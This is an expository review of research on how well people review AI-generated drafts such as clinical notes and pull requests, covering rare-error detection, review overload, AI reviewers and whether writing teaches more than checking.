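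People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did (summarized in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six radiologists did.

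Not every experiment finds this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss rare targets more often, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in airport security screeners and drivers, and has proved hard to reduce.

The programming experiment suggests that something similar happens with AI drafts, although searching an image differs from reading a document. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks were not identical, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If the result holds up, a single good draft may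 be enough to make a reviewer less careful.

### Do reviewed drafts contain more errors than unaided work?

The number of errors that remain after review depends on three things:

errors that remain = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts, 5% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch a third of those errors. Reviewers would then correct about 17 of the 50 faulty drafts, and the other 33 would go out with the error.

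Suppose the same clinicians would make a serious error in 2% of the documents they wrote alone. Without AI, 20 faulty documents would go out, fewer than with the drafts. To match that, reviewers would have to catch at least 30 of the 50 errors in the drafts, or 60%. The required detection rate is 1 − (unaided error rate ÷ draft error rate). If reviewers caught at most a third of the errors, the drafts would need an error rate of 3% or less.

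The first two figures are close to those from Davis and from Biro's simulation, but they come from different tasks. A doctor who has just seen a patient may catch far more than a third of the errors in the note. The 2% is invented, and the formula assumes that all errors are equally serious and that reviewers add none of their own.

Clinicians also make errors when they work without AI. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. In the Seoul audit, doctors' handwritten notes often lacked the same items as the AI drafts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who checked summaries of simulated patient records found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by other clinicians. The kinds of error may differ, though. O'Kane and colleagues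 report that AI is less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it.

Those comparisons concern AI drafts that nobody had reviewed. When researchers compare people who work with AI and people who work alone, the results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024) studied people who label educational material with the skills it teaches. AI suggestions saved them almost 50% of their time but made them less accurate than people without suggestions. Lijo cites an experiment with management consultants in which researchers deliberately chose a task the AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

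Studies differ on whether dictated notes contain more errors than typed ones. Zhou and colleagues found 0.3 errors per 100 words in the signed notes, compared with 0.45 in typed notes from an earlier study of theirs. They also cite an Australian study of emergency doctors who dictated and corrected their own notes, without a transcriptionist. Those notes contained 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones and took 18% longer.

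The average across many kinds of task is more favorable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of those people were not checking long drafts, so the average is weak evidence about clinical notes. It does suggest that in tasks where the AI is already better, work written by people alone is a weak standard of accuracy, and a reviewer may sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

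### Do better models help?

A better model makes fewer errors but may also make its reviewers less watchful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from test scores. Some had recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75%. They knew which AI they had and practiced with feedback before the main part of the task.

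The recruiters with the better AI made less accurate decisions. They spent less time on each application and followed the AI more often, while those with the weaker AI put in more effort and learned to work around its mistakes. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The effect may be smaller for drafts, because a yes-or-no recommendation is much easier to accept without thinking than a page of text.

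A better AI may not reduce errors in the finished work, even when reviewers behave sensibly. In Lijo's model, a better AI lets the reviewer stop checking sooner, but the risk of a remaining error is the same. If a missed error wastes ten hours, about 0.85% of documents go out with an error, whether the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong or 1%. That share falls only when the AI's own error rate drops below it.

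Reviewers who overestimate the model do worse. If they believe it errs ten times less often than it does, they save about 12 minutes of checking and repair per task, but the extra errors bring the total loss to 33.5 minutes. If they believe it errs ten times more often than it does, they lose only about seven minutes. Lijo tested overconfidence on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct.

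Whether reviewers' loss of vigilance can outweigh the benefit of a better model depends on how good they were to begin with. The invented figures below show how this works for 1,000 drafts.

| Reviewers | Drafts with a serious error | Share caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, older model | 5% | one-third | 33 |
| Weak, better model | 2% | none | 20 |
| Strong, older model | 5% | 90% | 5 |
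| Strong, better model | 2% | 50% | 10 |

The weak reviewers stop checking, yet fewer errors get through. They caught so few errors before that any model with an error rate below 3.3% would beat their old results even if nobody reviewed its work. The strong reviewers still catch half of the errors, but twice as many get through as before. Better models are therefore most likely to do harm where review currently works well.

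Detection rates could fall even if reviewers stay just as alert, because a better model may eliminate the obvious errors first. Similarly, when the transcriptionists edited the dictated notes, they removed most errors of every kind, but the share of remaining errors that involved clinical information rose from 15.8% to 26.9%.

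## Can human review keep up as the volume of drafts grows?

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how long they can spend on each draft, and language models have made drafts much faster to produce. Suppose a programmer has eight hours a week to review colleagues' code and needs 30 minutes to review one change properly, which is enough time for 16 changes. If the colleagues start using AI and submit 32, the programmer can spend 15 minutes on each or leave half of them unread. If the programmer still spends 30 minutes on each and the rest wait, the queue will grow by 16 changes a week and reach 160 after ten weeks. Reviewing all 32 properly would take 16 hours a week, leaving eight fewer for the programmer's other work.

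### Does overload turn review into a formality?

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito builds a general argument on this arithmetic. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items submitted in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewing time available. If V × L stays above C, Naito argues, review becomes nominal, meaning that people still approve things but no longer scrutinize them.

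Hiring may not keep up with the review load, because the load can grow by a percentage every year while institutions usually add reviewers a few at a time. With a fixed staff, the number of years until the load exceeds capacity is ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g), where s is capacity divided by the current load and g is the load's yearly growth. If reviewers are busy half the time and the load grows by 30% a year, it will exceed capacity in about 2.6 years. Each doubling of the staff adds only another 2.6 years unless the load's growth slows.

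Naito applies the argument to institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Anyone can submit work to them, mistakes can do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct, and a person or organization is held responsible for errors. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its caseload. The number of clinical notes is also limited, since an AI scribe writes about one per visit.

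The argument assumes that tools can speed up review only by a limited amount. By Naito's mathematics, reviewers never fall behind if their capacity grows by the same percentage as the load. Naito thinks this would require hiring at the same rate, but capacity could also keep pace if AI tools kept making review faster.

"Nominal" may also be too strong. Naito takes that part of the argument from earlier work, and the cited evidence from patent offices suggests a gradual decline. Promoted examiners have fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

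*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test, following 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which others review before someone merges it into the shared code.

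The company roughly met its target after ten months. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

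People still reviewed far more code than before, but the amount without human review grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number with a human review rose from about 89 to 211, while the number without one rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading.

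The company's code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. AI reviewers also took over much of the checking, covering 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

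Nobody outside this company could flood it with submissions, so overload can occur without the open submissions that Naito describes. Managers can cause it by setting a target for output but not for review. They can also drop that target, whereas a patent office can't stop inventors from applying.

### How developers experience the extra work

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers what had changed. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company who had experience of heavy review loads or of using AI for review, then surveyed 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026. To keep the survey short, they showed each person only some of the questions, so most of the comparisons with the time before AI rest on about 240 to 320 answers.

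Of those who answered, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools had already cleared up the small mistakes. Others had too much to read and had to pick what to look at. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these two situations, but 47% said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often.

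Keeping up had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The most common problem was the size of pull requests, which 47% said were too large at least half the time. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee said of pull request authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers also had to compensate for authors who didn't understand their own code. In the survey, 49% of respondents said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it had become less common. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely, but one interviewee now scrutinized every pull request as if an intern had written it, because the interviewee couldn't tell how closely the author had looked at it. Subtly incorrect code had also become more common according to 40% of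 respondents, while 26% said it had become less common.

More respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer (47%) than said it had become more common (20%). They also reported fewer repeated mistakes, although several interviewees had complained of more. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so the burden may be greatest for the people who already do the most reviewing.

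Programmers have traditionally learned from each other through review, but this seems to be weakening. Most respondents (62%) agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee used to teach engineers through review but now felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because the authors handed every comment to their AI. Half of the respondents found review less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28% did not.

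In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, while 38% disagreed, a gap small enough to be chance. The survey measured perceptions and didn't test what anyone knew, so this result isn't evidence that reviewers understand the code as well as before. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

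### Who bears the cost?

An hour that an author saves by using AI can become an extra hour of work for a reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. One wrote that "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour," it feels unfair and unsustainable.

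A pull request can look finished while leaving the reviewer to work out its purpose, whether anyone tested it properly and who will maintain it. Rahman and colleagues call this burden "reviewability debt". Passing the automatic tests doesn't settle these questions. When asked about a change that was meant to reorganize code without altering its behavior and that passed the tests, 52% of respondents said they would probably accept it from a human without asking for more explanation, while 20% said the same of an AI-authored change. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so the true gap may be smaller.

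Most respondents protected their time by setting conditions before they started reading. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reasons for putting off a pull request were a vague or generic description (65%), a very large change that wasn't divided into parts (51%), and a change in behavior without added tests (51%). Only 19% applied the same conditions to AI-authored and human-authored work.

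*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes a similar shift of work in 1,154 posts from online developer forums. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day reviewing. The researchers found the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so the sample is full of complaints and can't show how common such workloads are.

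Reviewers skim for other reasons too. For *A Second Set of Eyes*, Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 technical writers about how colleagues review software manuals and guides, most of them written by people. One writer had watched reviewers read the title and first line, then only the headings, then nothing, and still approve the document. Reviewers put their own jobs first, and the writers had no authority to change that. Some reviewers also knew too little. One participant checked a senior colleague's work only for typos because the colleague knew that part of the product much better.

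A developer with a free afternoon may still have no reason to read a manual closely, so more hours would not fix all of this. The writers had more success when they showed reviewers a draft early and asked specific questions that only an engineer could answer, such as where information goes after a given step. This takes less of the reviewer's time and makes it harder to approve a draft without reading it.

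### Reducing the load on reviewers

Some teams limit the size of submissions. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues studied, one developer described coworkers who won't review a pull request of 500 lines or more. Splitting a 1,000-line change into five parts leaves the same amount of code to read, so it saves time only if the parts are easier to understand or the author removes unnecessary code. A size limit can also lead to more submissions. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted to cap how many AI-authored pull requests one person could have open at once, but that can make each one longer.

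Naito proposes limiting the total load by fixing an institution's weekly reviewing hours. People who submitted unusually many or complex items would have to spend their own time on each extra item, for instance by waiting in person. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this delayed overload from year five to year eight. The benefit depended on a complexity score based on counts of features such as pages and patent claims. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme did better than simply adding reviewers in fewer than half of the runs.

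Asking authors to check their own work before review was the most popular strategy among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed. About 41% had used it or seen it used, and 27% placed it among the two most helpful. Suppose the author spends 15 minutes on a check that cuts the review from 30 minutes to 20. The total work rises by five minutes per change, but the reviewer can cover 24 changes in eight hours instead of 16. The check also requires the author to read the code. But authors may have an AI do the check and pass on the result unread, as some already do with reviewers' comments.

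Reviewers can also sort changes by risk. With 32 changes and eight hours, a reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of the eight riskiest and ten minutes on each of the other 24. That is better than spending 15 minutes on each if the reviewer can tell which changes are risky. Changes to passwords and permissions are easy to recognize. But one of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the way people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

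### Reading a random sample

When a team has too many drafts to read, it can check a random sample to estimate what share contain serious errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 drafts and finds no serious errors. If the true share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

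This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every serious error in the sample. The doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a third. At that detection rate, finding nothing in 300 drafts would only show that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3%. Naito suggests planting known errors from time to time to measure how well reviewers catch them. The estimate also applies only to drafts like those in the sample, so a new model or a different kind of task requires a new sample.

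Sampling doesn't correct errors in the drafts that nobody reads. If the 300 came from a batch of 10,000, an error rate just under 1% would leave almost 100 serious errors in the other 9,700. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but a hospital could hardly justify a mistake in a patient's record by saying it was within the expected range. At 30 minutes per draft, reviewing the sample would take 150 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole batch. The reviewer would have a good estimate of the model's error rate but wouldn't know what was in the other 97% of the drafts.

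### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every draft, and 82% of the developers in the Newman survey had used AI for review. Most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

But Newman and colleagues found that neither using AI for review nor seeing AI comments on the code under review was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and neither was doing so more often. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, in which case they might be even further behind without it. A survey at one point in time can't rule this out, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless.

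The tools also create extra work. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least that often. After relying on AI, 46% often worried that their own review was insufficient.

A second AI reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the first catches 70 of 100 faulty changes and the second catches 70% of the remaining 30, only nine get through, but all 30 do if the second has the same blind spots. Omissions may be one shared weakness, since all the tools in Litvak's test missed the same seven. A technical writer told Bhat and colleagues that a language model "doesn't know what to look for if something is missing".

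Naito objects that a person who must answer for the result would also have to verify the AI reviewer. A team could do this without rereading everything by checking a random sample of the changes the AI approved, though sampling has the limits described above.

### Machine-checked proof

For some software, a mathematical proof can replace part of the human review. In formal verification, someone specifies exactly what a program must do or never do, then proves that the program meets that specification. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step is faulty, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

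Writing such proofs by hand takes too much work for most software. The proof for one operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. The method becomes practical for more programs if a language model writes most of the proof. For example, a proof might show that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Such a guarantee is much stronger than a reviewer's approval or a clean sample, but it covers only the stated property, so a library that never crashes can still calculate the wrong answer. People still have to check that the statement describes what they want, which may take much less time than reading the code. Nobody has a comparable way to state what would make a medical note faithful to a conversation, so proof can't help much with Gordon's patient. Proof also doesn't improve the reviewer's knowledge of the work, since a programmer can be certain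 that a library is free of memory errors without knowing how it works.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some programmers have already stopped reviewing code. A team at StrongDM, a security software company, works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the team writes specifications and scenarios, from which AI agents write the code and test it until it works. According to StrongDM, people concentrate on stating what they want and on correcting the system as a whole. Willison (2026), a software developer who had seen a demonstration, placed the team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption. The term comes from Dan Shapiro's five levels of AI-assisted programming and alludes to factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

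In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review gives only an appearance of safety while delaying everyone's work. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, yet their comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the author intended, and seldom about deep errors. When an AI wrote the code, people tend to approve it because it looks right and passes the tests. *Looks Fine to Me*, in which programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects, gives Monperrus's argument some support.

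Monperrus presents no new data. Despite the paper's title, the proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of system design, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. In practice, this is a strict form of sorting by risk. Monperrus also accepts that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

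Other organizations require a person to review every change. Newman and colleagues name two, the Debian operating system project and OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Both cite security and the need for a human to be responsible. Responsibility is also the main concern in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), which warns that existing regulation isn't ready for software that nobody has read. If such software fails, it is unclear who should have noticed.

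Review also keeps people informed about work they didn't do. One developer told Newman and colleagues that it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to let an AI reviewer run by itself. Monperrus replies that an AI can explain any change on request, in more detail than a busy colleague would. But people have to know what to ask about, and reviewers come across changes they would never have thought to look up. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation in which they pass on knowledge.

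The study of one company by He and colleagues comes closest to testing this dispute. Human review became thinner there without a visible drop in quality, which supports Monperrus's view. But people still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests, and the study may have ended too soon to show slow damage.

Requiring human review for everything doesn't give reviewers more time. The programmer with eight hours a week can still review only 16 changes properly, so a project that enforces the requirement has to find more reviewers or reject the other 16 changes. A volunteer project can refuse contributions, but this is much harder for a company that rewards its engineers for merging twice as many changes.

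## Why might writing teach more than checking?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time might learn less about a document than its author does. Psychologists have studied a much simpler version of this problem since the 1970s by comparing people who come up with a word themselves to people who only read it.

### The generation effect

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave some students cards that showed a word and the first letter of another, along with a rule connecting the two. If the rule was "synonym" and the card showed "rapid" and "f", the student said "rapid, fast". Other students saw both words and read them aloud. The rule and the letter left little room for choice, so both groups said nearly the same words, and nobody could gain an advantage by choosing memorable ones.

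In the first experiment, 24 students each went through 100 cards, then tried to pick the second word of each pair out of three options. The students who had produced the words recognized more of them and felt surer of their answers. Slamecka and Graf called this advantage the generation effect and found it in four more experiments, including one in which students wrote down all the words they could remember. In two of the experiments, they told only some students that a memory test was coming, and this made no difference. Producing a word seemed to help people remember it whether or not they were trying to.

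The benefit was narrow, though. With rhyming pairs such as "save" and "cave", students got better at recognizing the word they had produced but not the printed word, even though they had used it to find the other. The pattern was less clear when they had to recall the words. If documents work the same way, a doctor who writes the assessment but leaves the patient's history to an AI scribe would remember the assessment better, but not the history.

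In their meta-analysis *The generation effect*, Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 86 studies and found that people who produced material scored an average of 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who read it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who produced the material would outscore about 66% of those who read it.

The effect can also shrink or disappear. The economist Johan Fourie notes in *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026) that most of these studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and that the advantage shrinks as the material gets more complex. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) cite experiments on arithmetic problems in which the advantage depended on people's strategies for retrieving the answers. According to research Matuschak quotes in *Generation effect*, people who produce a whole list of words often recall no more of it than people who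 read a whole list, and sometimes recall less. The suggested reason is that working out each word distracts them from the order of the list. This could be a problem for documents, where a reader has to see how the parts fit together.

Studies of longer texts are more encouraging. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) found that people who generated the content of a text learned more than people who read it, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. Extra time on the task did not explain the difference. But the researchers chose in advance what the learners should learn, whereas an author has to work out what the document should say.

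### What does composing add?

Suppose a doctor is writing a referral letter for a patient with high blood pressure. The patient says they stopped taking their tablets in March, but pharmacy records show they collected more in May. To write about the treatment, the doctor has to decide which account to believe, or call the patient. An AI draft might say only that the patient stopped in March. A reviewer who checks that sentence against a recording of the visit will find that it matches, and may never learn that the pharmacy records conflict with it.

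Fourie says writers start with incomplete and partly inconsistent impressions. Writing a sentence forces them to choose who did what and what caused it, which can reveal a missing step. Grey, who advises law firms for a software company, similarly claims in *Legal artificial intelligence is creating a hidden writing problem* that lawyers often discover their conclusions while drafting. Grey offers no data on AI drafts, but the idea fits a distinction in learning research. *Happy Together* (Roelle, Endres and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers expect generative activities to help people build a coherent understanding, and recall practice to make it last. Composing should therefore improve comprehension as well as memory.

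Outlining provides a rough test of whether writing teaches more than checking. *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text* (Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, 2023) found that students who outlined a text while reading it scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on both memory and comprehension than students who didn't. When instructors supplied the outline, the benefit was the same for memory but only about half as large for comprehension.

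A supplied outline is like an AI draft in that someone else has already decided what matters and how it fits together. If the comparison holds, a reviewer could remember what a document says almost as well as its author and still understand it less, and a quiz on the facts would not show the difference.

### How much do people learn by writing?

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics*, combined 56 experiments in which schoolchildren wrote about a subject as part of their lessons. On average, writing raised their test scores by 0.30 standard deviations. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), this means about 61% of the children who wrote did better than the average child in the comparison groups. If writing had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Graham and colleagues left out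 studies in which one group had more time to learn, so extra study time probably doesn't explain the benefit.

Individual studies found effects well above and below that average. In one, 73 tenth-graders each wrote a textbook article about biotechnology. Half then wrote a newspaper article on the subject, while the rest did activities such as worksheets or copying from the board. Eight weeks later, the newspaper group was 1.09 standard deviations ahead. That is a very large effect, but each group had only two classes, so differences between the classes may explain part of it.

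The type of writing might matter too. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives an average effect of 0.42 for argumentative texts and 0.34 for informational ones. Only seven studies covered argumentative writing, and the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it may be because weighing evidence teaches more than setting out facts.

This research is weak evidence about experts who review drafts. The children were learning a subject for the first time, and most of the studies compared writing with lessons that had less demanding activities or no comparable activity. A doctor who checks a draft closely may think harder than a child copying from the board. Fourie also points out that the studies don't separate the effect of producing a text from the effects of revising it, checking it and getting feedback. A reviewer still does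 some of these things, so might keep part of the benefit.

### What happens when people offload the work?

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments, with 172 participants each, on how offloading affects memory. On a tablet, participants copied a pattern of everyday objects by dragging pictures into an empty grid. They couldn't see the pattern and the grid at the same time, so they had to memorize several pictures at a time or keep going back to look.

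In the first experiment, half of the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to see the pattern. The others could look immediately, and they looked more often, 3.6 times per pattern compared with 2.3. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds compared with 55 (not counting the waits), and made no more errors. But in a surprise memory test afterward, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, while the participants who had to wait put back 7.1.

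In the second experiment, which used patterns of eight pictures, the researchers told half of the participants about the memory test beforehand. Those participants looked less often and later placed about one more picture per pattern correctly than the others.

In the third, some participants had to copy one picture at a time, so they offloaded as much as possible. Those who weren't warned about the later test placed only 1.8 of 12 pictures correctly. Those who were warned placed 4.2, close to the scores of participants who could copy however they liked (4.7 unwarned and 5.2 warned), but they still remembered slightly fewer of the pictures themselves. People could therefore offload the work and remember nearly as much if they spent longer on it, in this case 45 seconds per pattern instead of 35.

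Slamecka and Graf's students remembered the words they had produced whether or not they expected a test. People who offload memory to an aid may need a reason to remember, and a busy doctor has little reason to memorize a note that will stay in the record. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on offloading, cites evidence that people offload more than necessary, and do so more if they were allowed to earlier. However, copying pictures doesn't involve deciding whether the pattern is right, so judging a draft might leave a stronger memory than copying does.

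### When does reading teach more?

Beginners can learn more by studying a finished solution than by trying to produce one. A student who has never solved an equation like 3(*x* − 2) = 12 has to keep track of the goal, the rules and the current line while guessing what to try next. A worked example shows every line, so the student can concentrate on why each one follows from the last. Students who study such examples tend to do better on later tests than students who solve the problems without guidance. Psychologists call this the worked example effect.

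The worked example effect appears to contradict the generation effect. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller suggest in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity* that the complexity of the material explains the difference. A person can learn the word pair "rapid, fast" without thinking about any other pair, but the parts of an equation make sense only together, and a beginner may not be able to hold them all in mind. On this view, worked examples help with complex material and generating helps with simple material. Most professional documents are complex, at least for a trainee, so this is a serious objection to the idea that everyone should write their own.

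An AI draft may not be a good worked example, however. It may be wrong in ways a trainee can't detect, and a finished note usually leaves out the reasoning that led to it. To learn from the draft, the trainee also has to study it, which takes longer than approving it.

Reading can be demanding. The students who made outlines were also reading, and they learned much more than those who only read. A reviewer looking for omissions has to work out what the document should contain, which is part of an author's job. Fourie adds that many students hand in an essay, get a grade and rarely revise it. A model that found contradictions in their essays and made them fix these might give them more practice than writing alone.

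Time saved on wording can also go into the argument. In Fourie's model, an author with *B* hours who needs *c*<sub>v</sub> hours to write a version of an argument and *c*<sub>s</sub> hours to check it can examine

*n* = *B* / (*c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>s</sub>)

versions. With 40 hours, seven to write each version and one to check it, the author can examine five. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the author can examine 20. The benefit should be greatest for researchers who write in a second language. Fourie imagines one who takes three hours over a page that a native speaker writes in one, and whose evidence is no worse for it.

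Authors don't always use the time this way. Fourie cites a 1994 study of word processors, which made revision much easier. Writers using them revised more often, but a larger share of their revisions left the meaning unchanged.

### Does it matter which part of the writing AI does?

Fourie, who disclosed using several AI models to draft and revise the paper, thinks both sides treat writing as one activity when it is several. A model can put an argument into good English after the author has worked it out, or it can produce the first account of the problem before the author has one. Fourie expects only the second use to do much damage to the author's judgment.

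Fourie gives the example of a historian who has a document that the usual explanation of events can't account for. If the historian asks a language model for a draft first, it will probably return a clear version of the usual explanation. The historian can still edit the draft, but is now improving someone else's account and may never come back to the document. In an older experiment that Fourie cites, engineers who saw an example design copied its flaws even after explicit warnings about them.

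Fourie sums up the trade-off as *W* = *Q* + *ωJ*, where *Q* is the quality of the present text, *J* is the author's judgment afterwards, and *ω* is how much that judgment matters to whoever is deciding. An editor considering a single submission might set *ω* close to zero, but a university teaching first-year students shouldn't, and neither should a hospital that expects its junior doctors to become senior ones.

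Writing might teach more than checking if wording cannot be separated from thinking. The economist Deirdre McCloskey has argued that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. A researcher who gives a model five bullet points to turn into prose might never find out that the third contradicts the fifth. Fourie accepts much of this and concedes that separating wording from thinking works best for routine text, such as a description of a settled method, and worst for an original argument from uncertain evidence.

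Fourie recommends that authors write their own rough account before asking for a draft, but nobody has tested this on scholars. In the closest experiment Fourie found, people who reasoned privately before hearing someone else's explanation were almost as easily persuaded by it as people who hadn't.

### What do these theories predict?

A reviewer who reads a draft, notices nothing odd and approves it probably knows less about the work than its author. The gap is probably larger for questions about why the document says what it says than for questions about its contents. A more active reviewer, who decides what the document should contain before opening it and then compares the draft with its sources, would probably come much closer to the author's understanding. But active review would use up some of the time the draft saved, as the warning did in Grinschgl's third experiment.

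Experts should understand a draft more easily than novices because they can fit it into what they already know, but they won't necessarily remember it. Producing something has the clearest advantage over reading it when the material is simple, as a routine note is for an experienced doctor. Experts should also keep their unaided skill longer than novices because they start with more of it, although in Fourie's model it still fades without practice.

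The theories differ most on novices. Research on worked examples suggests that a trainee should learn more from studying good drafts of complicated cases than from struggling to write them, and that this advantage should shrink or reverse with experience. Fourie's model suggests that trainees lose the most when AI writes the drafts, because an hour of writing adds more to their judgment than to an expert's, and because they are more likely to ask the AI for a complete answer. Both could be right if trainees first study a few drafts closely and then write their own, but a trainee who spends the day approving notes gets neither benefit.

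## Do reviewers understand a piece of work as well as its author would?

The most direct tests of whether reviewers understand work as well as its author would come from programming. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had people produce code with and without a language model, planted errors in that code, and timed how long each person took to find them. Someone who understands a program should quickly notice that it has changed.

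### Finding changes in your own code

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least the basics of Java. Each had three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. They wrote the code for one task themselves, used a language model in a chat window for another, and only read the description of the third.

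This is a crossover design, in which everyone goes through every condition. The researchers could compare each person's results across conditions, so someone who was quick at everything didn't skew the comparison. They also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition, because otherwise the effects of an easy task or fatigue could have been mistaken for an effect of the model.

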